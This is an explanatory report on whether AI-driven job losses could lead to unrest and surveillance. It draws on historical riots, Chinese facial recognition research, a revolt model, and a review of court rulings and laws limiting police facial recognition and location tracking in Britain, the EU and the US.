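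Workers' share of American business income was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. It was 63.9 percent in early 2000, as Crosby (2026) notes in *A new low for American workers*. AI can explain only a small part of this decline, because most of it came more than a decade before ChatGPT. The share has been mostly between 54 and 57 percent since 2010, according to a chart by Phillips (2026) in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. A falling share also doesn't prove that anyone lost a job, since profits can grow faster than wages.

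### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

The strongest evidence that machines can cause unrest comes from the Swing riots, which began in England in August 1830. Farm laborers had earned up to half of their winter income by threshing, which meant beating grain loose by hand. A threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive if driven by horses, and about ten times if driven by water. Laborers set fires, attacked officials and broke machines in more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties. The riots are named after the fictional "Captain Swing" who signed threatening letters to farmers.

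Caprettini and Voth's *Rage against the Machines* (2020) compares 9,674 parishes. It identifies threshing machines from newspaper advertisements and farm surveys, and riots from court records and newspapers. The probability of a riot was 13.6 percent in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 percent in parishes with one.

That difference alone does not prove that the machines caused the riots because, for example, farmers may have avoided buying them where they feared trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. A parish's soil had nothing to do with how restless its people were, so any effect on riots should come through the machines. Parishes with heavier soil had fewer machines and fewer riots in 1830, although they had been no calmer in earlier decades.

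By this method, each recorded machine led to more than six extra riots. The true effect of one machine is probably far smaller, because most machines left no trace in the records, so each recorded machine represents several. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had published an advertisement that mentioned one.

The link between machines and riots was weaker where laborers had other options. In the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, it was only a third as strong as in the other half. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land, so that laborers could no longer keep a cow or a few sheep there. Caprettini and Voth call both results suggestive because they could not use the soil method for them. Voth has compared the riots to a wildfire, which needs both a match and a dry forest, according to the American Economic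 Association.

Caprettini and Voth write that technological unemployment has rarely caused unrest since the Swing riots of the early 1830s, but they don't claim this will continue. Threshing was the main source of winter income for the largest group of workers in most counties. Threshing machines eliminated that income within a couple of decades and created no new skilled jobs. Later technologies replaced telephone operators and secretaries more gradually, and these workers were a small part of the workforce.

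So far AI looks more like the later cases. Call center jobs have dropped slowly, by 5 percent over almost three years, and unemployment insurance replaces some lost income in most democracies. When companies stop hiring instead of laying people off, the people affected have no job to walk out of. Graduates who fail to get a first job may also never meet one another, unlike the Swing rioters, who were neighbors and had lost the same work at the same time. On the other hand, young people with free time and no employer to fear have less to lose by protesting, and AI could start to replace workers much faster.

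### Votes and strikes instead of riots

In modern democracies, people hurt by automation have often responded through their votes. Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found in 2018 that Donald Trump gained more support in 2016 in parts of the United States where industry had adopted more robots. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig reported in 2021 that, in 13 western European countries, people more vulnerable to replacement by industrial robots were more likely to vote for the radical right. Votes like these could lead to more surveillance even without riots, if the parties that gain from them favor tougher policing. Both studies are about factory robots, and office workers who lose out to AI may not react the same way.

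Strikes over AI have also stayed within ordinary bargaining. American film and television writers struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI, and won a rule that studios cannot require them to use it. Actors struck for 118 days that year and won rules on consent and payment for digital copies of themselves. Video game performers struck over similar demands in July 2024 and reached a deal about a year later. These workers had leverage because studios could not yet make their products without them.

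On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on local measures to restrict the construction of data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, and Political Wire reported that voters sided against the data centers in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B, a nonprofit news organization. The votes show that people angry at the AI industry can win through ordinary politics. They are weak evidence of anger about jobs, though, because Capital B reported that opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

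Authorities sometimes monitor ordinary politics too, as the fusion center warning about opponents of license plate cameras showed. But this part of the cycle would work as researchers fear only if many more people lost work and concluded that voting and bargaining do not help.

### What Chinese police bought after unrest

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether unrest makes a government buy surveillance technology, and whether the technology then reduces unrest. They compared Chinese prefectures, administrative areas that usually consist of a city and its surroundings, using news reports of 9,267 incidents of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and police contracts with facial recognition companies. The contracts came from a database of almost three million government purchases.

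Police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after local unrest. When incidents rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a figure typically varies, purchases then rose by 0.2 standard deviations. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that police were reacting to events rather than preparing for them.

Some third factor, such as a boom in one city, might still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To rule this out, the researchers used local weather. It affects whether a city has a protest on a day when people are protesting elsewhere in China, but it is not itself a reason to buy facial recognition. Unrest that the weather could explain was followed by even larger purchases, of about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

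It was harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because police buy the most software where they expect the most unrest. The researchers therefore measured how much the number of incidents rose when the weather favored protest. This rise was smaller by a quarter in prefectures with one standard deviation more police facial recognition, and by about half where police also had more high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI that hospitals, schools and other public bodies bought from the same companies.

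These results are good evidence that facial recognition helped Chinese police suppress unrest, but the effect was only partial. Unlike the weather, the amount of software a prefecture owned did not vary by chance. Only about a quarter of the incidents were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as threats of a boycott, though the results were similar for all three kinds. The data also come from news reports in a country with censorship. Beraja and colleagues say they do not believe AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

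The study also found a smaller cycle that can happen without job losses. Companies that won a police contract after unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of almost half, and became three times as likely to start exporting. Unrest in one place can therefore lead to better and more widely available surveillance software elsewhere.

### Does the same happen in democracies?

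A second study, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), covers 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI from 2008 to 2021. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import it from China in years when they had unrest, but mature democracies were not.

The result is only partly reassuring because the data cover imports, which leaves out police forces that buy from companies in their own country. The United States was the second-largest exporter, with 215 deals to China's 250, and its police have many domestic suppliers. In the study, mature democracies did not turn to China after unrest, but they may have bought more at home.

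Three of the researchers, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, wrote in the Taipei Times (2024) that they think the imports and the decline of institutions both result from a government's pursuit of more political control, and that the imports did not cause the decline. If so, facial recognition is less dangerous in a country where courts, elections and the press still work, though it would be available to any government that wanted to weaken them.

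Britain is a clear example of a democracy responding to unrest with plans for more surveillance. On August 1, 2024, two days after rioters attacked police in Southport, the prime minister announced a plan to share intelligence, restrict rioters' movements and use more facial recognition (*Prime Minister Keir Starmer's statement in Downing Street*). He said of the violence, "It's not protest." The government's press notice, *Prime Minister launches new clamp down on criminal and violent disorder*, promised only to consider how police could use facial recognition more widely. On August 9, more than two dozen rights groups asked him to drop the idea of expanding its use, writing that this "would make our country an outlier in the democratic world," according to Statewatch's *UK* (2024).

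The government went ahead slowly. A year after the riots, it announced ten live facial recognition vans for seven police forces. Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans* reports that in January 2026 the government said it would increase the number to 50 and spend £115 million over three years on AI for policing. Statewatch reports that by then the official purpose of the vans was to catch violent and sexual offenders in high-crime areas. Four months later, the Metropolitan Police used the cameras on the day of the Robinson march.

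This looks like the Chinese pattern, in which purchases followed unrest. However, a single country cannot show what would have happened without the riots, and British police had been expanding their use of facial recognition since 2015. The riots probably sped up that expansion. They also had little to do with jobs, since they began with false claims about the Southport killer.

In Britain, unlike in China, the expansion also met public resistance. Campaigners went to court, and the Home Office has since promised a specific law. Elsewhere, unrest has led to less surveillance. After the George Floyd protests of 2020, Boston and Portland, Oregon, banned their police from using facial recognition. The difference is probably that those protests were against the police. A government is more likely to limit police powers when the public blames the police for unrest than when it blames rioters.

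### When does revolt pay?

Surveillance could cause more unrest by making people angry, and research on backlash gives some support for this. Researchers who worry about a cycle are more concerned that surveillance will work and protest will stop. Those who profit from AI would then have less reason to share the gains.

Economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson set out a model that fits this worry in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). They imagine a country where a rich minority rules and nobody else can vote. The rich receive a share θ (theta) of the country's income. The majority can revolt and take everything, but the revolt destroys a share μ (mu) of all income. Without a revolt the majority receives 1 − θ, and after a revolt it receives 1 − μ. Revolt therefore pays when

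θ > μ

AI that replaces workers raises θ by shifting income from wages to company owners. Surveillance raises μ by helping police find organizers early and by making a revolt bloodier or longer.

The rulers can also prevent a revolt by sharing. Suppose they tax all income at a rate τ (tau) and divide the money equally among everyone. If the rich are a share δ (delta) of the population, the lowest tax rate that makes revolt pointless is

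τ = (θ − μ) / (θ − δ)

This leaves out the economic cost of taxation, which Acemoglu and Robinson include. The table uses invented numbers for a country of 100 people, ten of them rich, with a total income of 100.

| Case | θ | μ | Majority's income without sharing | What a revolt would leave it | Tax needed to prevent revolt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.35 | 0.40 | 65 | 60 | none |
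| AI replaces some workers | 0.50 | 0.40 | 50 | 60 | 25% |
| AI replaces more workers | 0.60 | 0.40 | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Same job losses, plus surveillance | 0.60 | 0.65 | 40 | 35 | none |

Once AI has replaced more workers, rulers without surveillance have to give up 20 of their 60 to avoid a revolt. With surveillance they can keep all 60, which leaves the majority 20 poorer than without surveillance, although AI has taken no further jobs. Surveillance would also let the rulers go on replacing workers until θ reaches 0.65 before they had to share anything.

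Acemoglu and Robinson use the model mainly to explain why elites extended the vote. Rulers can break a promise to share once the crowds go home. Suppose a revolt is possible only one year in ten. Even if the rulers share everything equally in that year, the majority gets 90 once and 40 in each of the other nine years. That averages 45 a year, less than the 60 a revolt would leave them. The majority has no reason to accept, so the rulers have to concede something harder to take back, such as the vote.

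The aftermath of the Swing riots partly fits this. The army put the riots down and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. But the riots also frightened the small group of men who could vote. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in 2015 that English constituencies with more riots nearby elected more supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831, and Parliament extended the vote in 1832. The new voters were mostly middle-class men, not farm laborers. An earlier version of Caprettini and Voth's study, *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that new technology spread more slowly for decades in the areas that had rioted. The published article leaves out this result, so it deserves less weight.

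### Where elections break the model

In a democracy, the majority can vote for the tax without threatening a revolt. Once AI has replaced more workers, as in the last two rows of the table, voters could choose a tax of 40 percent or more whether μ is 0.40 or 0.65. Surveillance that makes revolt hopeless would then not change how the country shares its income, as long as people can still organize, campaign and vote freely.

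Elections do not guarantee that voters will use this power. Workers' share of American business income fell by 11 percentage points between 2000 and 2026, a period with seven presidential elections. This share is measured before taxes and government benefits, so it doesn't show how much of the loss voters recovered through redistribution, but they did not stop the decline.

Surveillance can also affect politics before an election, because new parties and campaigns often begin with meetings and marches that cautious people might avoid if they are being watched. The evidence on chilling effects is too thin to say how much this would matter. Noncitizens would probably lose the most, because they cannot vote and protest is one of their few ways to influence politics.

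Acemoglu and Robinson also consider whether the rich might overthrow a democracy. If voters chose the 25 percent tax in the table, the rich would lose 10 of their 50, so they would gain from a coup that cost them less than a fifth of their income. With the 40 percent tax they would lose 20 of 60, and the threshold would rise to a third. In the model, job losses from AI therefore give the rich more reason to attempt a coup, and surveillance could lower its cost by helping to suppress resistance.

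The model also treats the majority as one person who decides whether to revolt, while real people can stay home and hope that others take the risk. Nor does it account for growth. If AI doubled total income to 200 and the majority received only 40 percent, its income would rise from 65 to 80. The model still predicts a revolt, because a revolt would leave the majority with 120, but people whose incomes are rising may well see no reason to risk one.

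### Would governments still need their citizens?

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI took over most of these roles, officials would have less reason to listen to the public, even if elections continued. This could happen without an AI rebellion or a planned takeover. The researchers also expect the changes to reinforce one another. For instance, companies that earn more from AI could spend more on lobbying for laws that favor it.

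A government that needs thousands of officers to hold back a crowd depends on their obedience, and in past revolutions some officers refused to obey. Software reduces the number of officers needed. In the Chinese study, police departments hired significantly fewer officers in the year after they bought facial recognition, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a related argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), which compares AI to oil. A government funded by oil does not depend on taxes from a productive, educated population, so it has less reason to invest in its people or grant them rights. They expect AI to have the same effect on governments and companies. They also predict that companies will replace junior employees first and then move up the ranks. The payroll data from Brynjolfsson and colleagues fit the first half of that prediction,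 since employment fell among the youngest workers, but do not yet support the second half, because experienced workers kept their jobs.

The comparison with oil is disputed. Using data going back to 1800, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo concluded in 2011 that dependence on oil and minerals does not generally lead to dictatorship. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the effect appears from the 1970s, when governments in many developing countries took oil profits from foreign companies. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, which many attribute to the strong institutions it already had. If this applies to AI, established democracies are more likely than young ones to stay democratic, and much depends on whether the profits go to a government that must face voters.

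Critics can also object that both arguments, like the earlier one about workers' leverage, assume AI will do nearly all valuable work. AI progress in 2026 has made that assumption harder to dismiss, but the labor data show nothing close to that level of automation.

Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, argues that the government should aim for full employment rather than rely on cash payments to people who lose their jobs, Irwin and Brown report. He would use revenue from AI to create jobs in areas such as caregiving, education and public services, because workers who can easily find another job can demand better pay. These jobs would also give people some leverage because they could strike, which they could not do if they lived on payments and the government cut them. But if AI became able to teach and care for people too, these jobs would exist only because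 voters were willing to pay for them.

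## Laws, courts and oversight: which limits have worked

In Maine, Homeland Security policy forbade agents to threaten observers with a watchlist, and agents did it anyway. The wording of a limit is therefore a poor guide to its effect. The evidence that a safeguard works falls into three grades:

- **On paper.** A law, ruling or policy contains the limit, but there is no known case in which it stopped or punished a use.
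- **Enforced.** A court, regulator or official has used the limit to stop a practice, throw out evidence or punish an agency.
- **Measured.** Somebody has counted what police did before and after, and the count changed.

The third grade is hard to reach because it depends on figures that most agencies do not publish. Courts have also tested many of these limits in cases about ordinary police work, so how well they would work at a march is partly a guess.

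### British police after the Cardiff case

Edward Bridges won his appeal against South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition in August 2020, on three of five grounds. The Court of Appeal found that the force's rules left officers too free to choose whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, and that the force's assessment of the data protection risks was faulty as a result. The force had also breached its legal duty to promote equality, because it had never properly checked whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities.

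Bridges lost on proportionality, the ground that matters most for marches. He wanted the judges to weigh the effect on everyone the cameras had scanned. The judges held that the effect on him was negligible and did not become weightier because other people were also affected: "It is not a question of simple multiplication." This makes a chilling effect hard to argue in a British court, because a march can lose a large part of its crowd even when the harm to each person who stays home is small.

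South Wales Police stopped using live facial recognition after the judgment and rewrote its rules. National guidance followed in 2022. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory tested the software that police in South Wales and London were using, and found no statistically significant differences by sex or ethnicity at a match threshold of 0.6 or higher. London's police now use 0.64. Without the ruling, the forces might not have commissioned that test.

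The Bridges ruling forced the police to write better rules, but it did not reduce scanning. The force scanned roughly 250,000 faces a year in 2017 and 2018, and 230,000 in the first three months of 2026.

In April 2026, the High Court dismissed Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo's case against the Metropolitan Police. Their case was narrower because they did not argue that the scanning was disproportionate. So the judges refused to admit expert reports on how well the cameras work, because the reports would not affect whether the policy was lawful, according to the court's summary.

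The police define a crime hotspot by laying a grid of hexagons over London and scoring each one on three years of crime data. According to *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026), a hexagon qualifies if it scores in the top quarter of its local police command's territory. This rule limits officers, but it is relative, so a quarter of the hexagons in even the safest part of London would qualify.

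On protest, the judges relied on the policy's requirement that officers consider the chilling effect before each deployment, which they called part of "a real and effective safeguard." They could not examine a decision to use the cameras at a protest, because the force first did so 25 days after the ruling. They also declined to consider permanent cameras, which they regarded as speculation, but the force announced permanent cameras for Oxford Street six months after the ruling.

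Thompson intends to appeal, and Big Brother Watch is asking supporters in *Facial recognition fight* to help fund the appeal. For now, the safeguard for protests depends on officers deciding for themselves whether a deployment would deter lawful protest, and nobody has reported a case in which they canceled one for that reason.

### Glukhin v. Russia

The clearest ruling on facial recognition and protest concerns Nikolay Glukhin, who rode the Moscow metro in August 2019 with a life-size cardboard cutout of a jailed activist. The cutout held a banner about the activist's case. Police found pictures on Telegram, a messaging app, and arrested Glukhin in the metro a week later. A Russian court fined him 20,000 rubles for not giving notice of a one-person demonstration.

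In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated the protester Nikolay Glukhin's rights to private life and free expression. Russia did not deny using facial recognition, and the judges saw no other explanation for how police had identified him so quickly from pictures that did not name him. They wrote that using the technology against peaceful expression was "incompatible with the ideals and values of a democratic society." They also held that live facial recognition needs the highest level of justification.

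Russia had left the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022, and Russian law forbids officials to carry out the court's recent judgments, so the ruling has no practical force there. It matters as a precedent in the 46 countries that remain in the Council of Europe, including Britain, where courts must take it into account.

It would be easiest to apply to a law like Hungary's, which made attending a march an offense. London police can argue that their case differs because they look for people wanted for something else and delete everyone else's data. A British judge would have to decide whether deleting the data is enough of a difference.

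### American courts on location data and license plates

The strongest American limits come from the Fourth Amendment and concern phones. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain long-term records of a suspect's phone location, so they generally need a warrant. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), it reached a similar conclusion about Google's location history, the kind of data police have used to list the phones near a protest.

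These rulings bind federal agents as well as local police, but they apply less clearly when an agency buys location data instead of demanding it. More than 70 Democratic members of Congress have asked the inspector general of Homeland Security to investigate the warrantless use of phone-tracking tools, according to NPR's *ICE has spun a massive surveillance web* (2026).

Two judges reached opposite results on license plate readers one day apart in October 2026. In Oklahoma, Tulsa County deputy Freddie Alaniz saw a Mazda with California plates and, with no evidence of a crime, searched for it in the database of Flock, the leading supplier of the cameras. He entered "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons, according to Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma* (2026). The search returned more than 50 records of the car's movements over a month.

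Alaniz then stopped the driver, Melisa Kyle, for following another car too closely. He held her until a police dog arrived, and officers arrested her on a drug charge. On October 1 Judge Sara Hill ruled that the database search was unconstitutional and threw out all the evidence that followed it. She called the network "a type of indiscriminate mass surveillance" (Constantin, 2026, *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional*).

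The next day a California judge dismissed a lawsuit over warrantless searches in San Jose, which has nearly 500 license plate readers. Two nonprofits, one of which serves Muslim residents, had sued under the state constitution. Nishar and Crocker (2026) wrote in *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling* that the nonprofits' lawyers will appeal.

The San Jose result is typical. Most courts rely on a 1983 Supreme Court case about a hidden radio beeper police used to follow a suspect, and conclude that drivers on public roads have no right to privacy about where they go. Three other federal courts in Oklahoma had disagreed with Hill, and her decision does not bind them. Flock expects a higher court to overturn it.

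Even if Hill's view prevailed, it would do little for protesters. Throwing out evidence helps a defendant at trial, but an observer whom agents look up, follow home and never charge would need a lawsuit like Hilton v. Mullin, and would first have to find out that the search took place.

Local politicians can act faster than judges. In October, the head of Ulster County in New York barred county agencies from deploying Flock cameras, Crow's Nest reported. But other agencies can still photograph cars on the same roads.

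### Subpoenas that the government withdrew

In September 2025, Meta emailed Sherman Austin, who runs an Instagram account about ICE activity in Long Beach, California, to say that the government had subpoenaed information about his account. Meta might have to hand it over in less than ten days. Austin had shared a post that identified an ICE agent from public information, including the agent's name tag. The subpoena's stated purpose was "Officer Safety/Doxing."

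Austin went to court within days to block this administrative subpoena, as did the anonymous owner of another account involved in the post. DHS withdrew both subpoenas. Steve Loney of the ACLU of Pennsylvania, who has represented several people in this position, told NPR that in every case he knew of, the department had withdrawn the subpoena when someone challenged it in court.

This partly enforced the limit, since the government did not get the names, but a withdrawn subpoena leaves no ruling that would stop the next one. The protection also depends on the platform telling users and on users finding a lawyer within days. The government does not publish how many subpoenas went unchallenged, so Loney's cases cannot show how often the tactic succeeds.

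A court order is a firmer limit because officials who disobey it could be in contempt of court. On November 12, 2026, the government agreed to a permanent injunction in a case about Eyes Up, an app for sharing videos of ICE operations, and a Chicago Facebook group that reported sightings of agents. The suit accused officials of pressing Apple and Facebook to remove them. FIRE, the free speech group that brought the case, says in *VICTORY* that the order prevents officials from censoring the two creators again. The order took nine months of litigation and protects only the people who sued.

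### The European ban on live identification

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions that the European Commission calls narrow. Police may use it to look for:

- specific victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and missing people
- the source of a specific and imminent threat to life, or of a terrorist threat
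- suspects in 16 listed crimes, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A country must also pass its own law before its police can use any of these exceptions. Joining an unauthorized march is not on the list, so police could not scan a crowd to find out who attended, though they could scan it for a murder suspect with approval for that search. The same article prohibits software that infers political opinions or trade union membership from people's faces or bodies.

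The act treats searches of recorded footage much more leniently. Police need approval from a judge or an administrative authority within 48 hours, except when making a first identification of a suspect from facts directly linked to an offense. Untargeted searches with no link to a crime are illegal. EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone these rules, along with most others for high-risk systems, until December 2027.

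Police could exploit the difference between live and later use by filming a march in the afternoon, searching the pictures in the evening and arguing that this was not live use. The act's definition of "real-time" includes short delays to prevent such evasion, but does not specify how many minutes or hours count as short.

The ban on live use took effect in February 2025, but its enforcement rules applied only from August 2026, and member states were slow to name the responsible authorities. Nobody could have used those rules against Hungary's police over the Budapest Pride march of June 2025. The act allows fines of up to €35 million, but each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined. Ireland and Denmark have treaty opt-outs from the parts on policing. The ban also covers only use, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, so a company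 may still sell police a live system.

There is little case law so far. Dostupný advokát's *Real-life application of AI Actu in practice*, a Czech legal article, describes what it calls the first practical decision on the exceptions. The decision was based on a passage in the act's preamble about weighing the circumstances of each case and the effect on people's rights. The ban has not yet been applied in practice to protests.

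Older data protection law has more of an enforcement record. In 2021 Sweden's privacy regulator fined the national police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, because officers had used Clearview AI's face search without authorization. It also ordered the police to tell the people whose data officers had uploaded, where secrecy rules allowed.

### Britain's planned law

The government intends to regulate facial recognition in a Police Reform Bill, which it had not yet put before Parliament by mid-November 2026. The rules would also cover public bodies other than the police, and a separate code would apply to shops and other businesses.

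Under the Home Office plan, police could use facial recognition only where "officers believe wanted people could be present in an area." That would be a weak limit in a large crowd. London's cameras raised one alert for about every 1,850 faces from January to April 2026, so police could reasonably expect wanted people in any crowd of a few thousand Londoners, including a protest march.

The proposed watchdog could seek an injunction against a force that breaks the rules, but the Home Office reserves injunctions for "extreme cases." A march is over in a day, so an injunction would normally come after it ended. The announcement does not mention independent approval before each deployment, which Liberty wanted and the EU requires. Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, has asked who would decide whether a particular use of the technology is acceptable. He also said that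 the police forces he observed used live cameras in different ways, a problem that binding national rules could fix.

Parliament can still change this. The Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) announced on November 25 that the committee would examine whether new police technology delivers the benefits that forces expect. Until the bill passes, the plan is not even a formal rule.

### City bans and how police got around them

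In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police from using facial recognition. Oakland, Boston, Minneapolis, Portland and others followed. The San Francisco ordinance also requires city departments to get approval from elected supervisors for other surveillance technology.

Bans on facial recognition stopped police from running their own software, but some officers asked other agencies to run searches for them. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that San Francisco police had asked outside agencies for at least five face searches since the city's ban, none of which produced a match. A police spokesman said the requests violated the ordinance, but the department faced no consequences. In Austin, Texas, which restricted the technology in 2020, officers had received the results of at least 13 searches from a neighboring force.

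New York has no ban, but police policy normally limits face searches to photos from arrests and parole. In April 2024 police wanted to identify a man who had allegedly thrown a rock during a pro-Palestinian protest at Columbia University. The news site THE CITY reported in July 2025 that a detective asked a fire marshal for help, and the marshal used Clearview AI to identify the suspect as a student, Zuhdi Ahmed. The fire department was not subject to the police policy. A judge dismissed the case against Ahmed in June 2025.

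New Orleans banned police from using facial recognition in December 2020 and allowed it again in 2022 for violent crimes. Officers had to send a picture to a state fusion center, where trained examiners checked the result, and the department had to report its searches to the city council.

From early 2023, however, officers received automatic alerts on their phones from Project NOLA, a private nonprofit with about 200 cameras that compared passing faces with a list of wanted people. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that these alerts had played a role in at least 34 arrests, some for nonviolent offenses, and that police had not told the council about them. Police chief Anne Kirkpatrick had paused the alerts a month earlier, after the newspaper began asking questions.

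This is one of the few cases in which a local rule visibly changed police behavior, but the change took about two years and happened because of reporters. The department could pause alerts to its own officers, while Project NOLA, which ran the cameras, kept them on.

A bigger gap is that cities cannot regulate federal agents. Minneapolis banned its police from using facial recognition in February 2021, but five years later ICE and Border Patrol agents scanned faces on its streets. Some states have cut ICE off from driver records in a system that American police forces share. Emily Tucker of Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology told NPR that ICE could buy much of the same information from data brokers.

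San Francisco has also had difficulty with its approval rule. During the George Floyd protests of 2020, its police watched demonstrators for about a week through a business district's private network of more than 300 cameras, without approval from the Board of Supervisors. Three protesters sued, and a judge ruled for the city in 2022, partly because police had used the same network before the rule took full effect. In 2024 voters let police try out new surveillance technology for a year before seeking approval.

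No published study appears to count how many protesters police identified before and after any of these bans. The reported workarounds number in the dozens, which could mean that the bans prevented most searches or that reporters found only a few of the workarounds.

### Rules that agencies write for themselves

In September 2023 the Department of Homeland Security adopted a directive on facial recognition for all its agencies. It required them to test the software for bias, let US citizens opt out of uses unrelated to law enforcement, and never take enforcement action based on a match alone. It also required the department's privacy and civil rights offices to review every new use.

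The government later rescinded the directive, along with a 2016 privacy policy for mobile apps, according to *Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) filed with three observers in July. In March 2025 the department also dismissed most of its civil rights staff. ICE began using the Mobile Fortify app two months later. Internal rules are a weak limit because a new administration can easily withdraw them and outsiders usually cannot sue to enforce them.

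The observers therefore rely on the Privacy Act, which Congress passed in 1974 after the Watergate scandal and the disclosure of the FBI's COINTELPRO program. The act bars federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights unless a statute or the person concerned allows it, or the record falls within "an authorized law enforcement activity." An agency that wants to use its records in a new way must publish a notice and give the public at least 30 days to comment. EPIC alleges that DHS did neither before it began collecting information on protesters.

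The law enforcement exception weakens this part of the Privacy Act. If following an ICE vehicle counts as interference, the department can describe a file on the driver who followed it as police work. The court has not ruled, so after half a century the provision has yet to protect protesters and observers in practice.

Detroit's police commission limited facial recognition to violent crimes and home invasions in September 2019. In January 2020, officers arrested Robert Williams in front of his family for a watch theft he had not committed. The software had matched a blurry still from the shop to his old driver's license photo. Then a security contractor who had not seen the theft picked him out of a set of photos.

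The new rule did not address that sequence, and it happened again. In February 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking, after a face search and another photo lineup. In June 2024 the city settled with Williams, paying him $300,000 and agreeing that officers may not make an arrest based only on a face search, or on a photo lineup that follows directly from one. The police must also review cases going back to 2017. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

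Detroit's rules on police use of facial recognition are much stronger than most because a judge can punish a breach. Elsewhere, police often ignore similar rules. The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people identified by facial recognition without any independent evidence against them.

London's Metropolitan Police has no outside enforcer of this kind for its facial recognition rules. Officers are supposed to compile a new watchlist for each deployment. The High Court accepted that the force may have used the same list at two places, but did not pursue the matter because the case was about the policy, not its application. Outsiders have to trust the police to follow this rule and to blur and delete unmatched faces, though the Information Commissioner's Office could inspect the system.

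The force needs intelligence of a threat before it can use the cameras, a rule Mark Rowley called a safeguard. The rule kept the cameras away from protests only until May 2026, and the intelligence that then satisfied it came from the violence of September 2025.

The published log of deployments lets outsiders check claims by the police and the press, but it doesn't prevent misuse. It omits the reasons for each deployment and the outcome of each arrest. When Statewatch asked for the full evaluation of the Croydon cameras, the force did not release it, saying the results would appear in its annual report.

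### What strict limits cost the police

Police object that every limit lets some offenders go, which is true in principle. New Orleans offers the best evidence of how many. Politico reported in October 2023 that police had run 15 searches in violent crime cases through the official channel over about a year. Nine found no match, and three of the other six pointed to the wrong person. The unofficial alerts contributed to at least 34 arrests in about two years. After ten men escaped from the city's jail in May 2025, Project NOLA's cameras spotted two of them.

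A broader study also supports the police. Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues compared 268 American cities from 1997 to 2020 and reported in 2024 that homicide and other serious violence declined more where police had adopted facial recognition. But cities that buy the software may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure. An earlier study by some of the same researchers linked the technology to a wider gap between Black and white arrest rates.

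How much a limit would hamper police depends heavily on the limit, as British figures show. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, 61 of the 528 arrests followed a live facial recognition alert, according to Biometric Update. At the 2026 carnival, police used the cameras to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions, the Home Office reports. The EU's list of crimes would probably have ruled out most of those seven arrests, and the other 79 people had apparently done nothing wrong that day.

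If a rule had only kept live cameras away from protests, London police would have made three fewer arrests by mid-October 2026, all at King's Cross on May 16, out of many hundreds that year. The police can answer that a future march may draw more dangerous people, which is possible but has not happened so far.

Liberty's broader proposal, to forbid all facial recognition at protests, would hinder investigations more because it would also cover searches of recorded footage. Investigators used these searches widely after the August 2024 riots, although nobody has published how many of the resulting arrests depended on them. A law could instead allow such searches only for people filmed committing violence.

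### The safeguards compared

No safeguard in the table has reached the third grade for protests. Where outsiders can get any figures, as in South Wales, the number of faces scanned has risen.

| Safeguard | Grade | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bridges ruling on watchlists, locations and bias checks | Enforced | Police rewrote the rules and now scan more faces |
| London's duty to consider chilling effects | On paper | Police judge their own deployments |
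| Glukhin v. Russia | On paper | Russia ignores it, and no other country's courts have to copy it |
| US warrant rule for phone location data | Enforced | Agencies may be able to buy the data |
| US warrant rule for plate searches | Enforced once | Most courts disagree, and it helps only people on trial |
| Court challenges to subpoenas | Enforced | Protects only users who learn of the subpoena and sue |
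| Injunction for the ICE-reporting app and group | Enforced | Covers two creators |
| US Privacy Act ban on protest records | On paper | Broad exception for law enforcement |
| EU ban on live facial recognition | On paper | Looser rules for recorded footage, uncertain fines for police |
| British Police Reform Bill | Not yet law | Police could meet the proposed test in almost any crowd |
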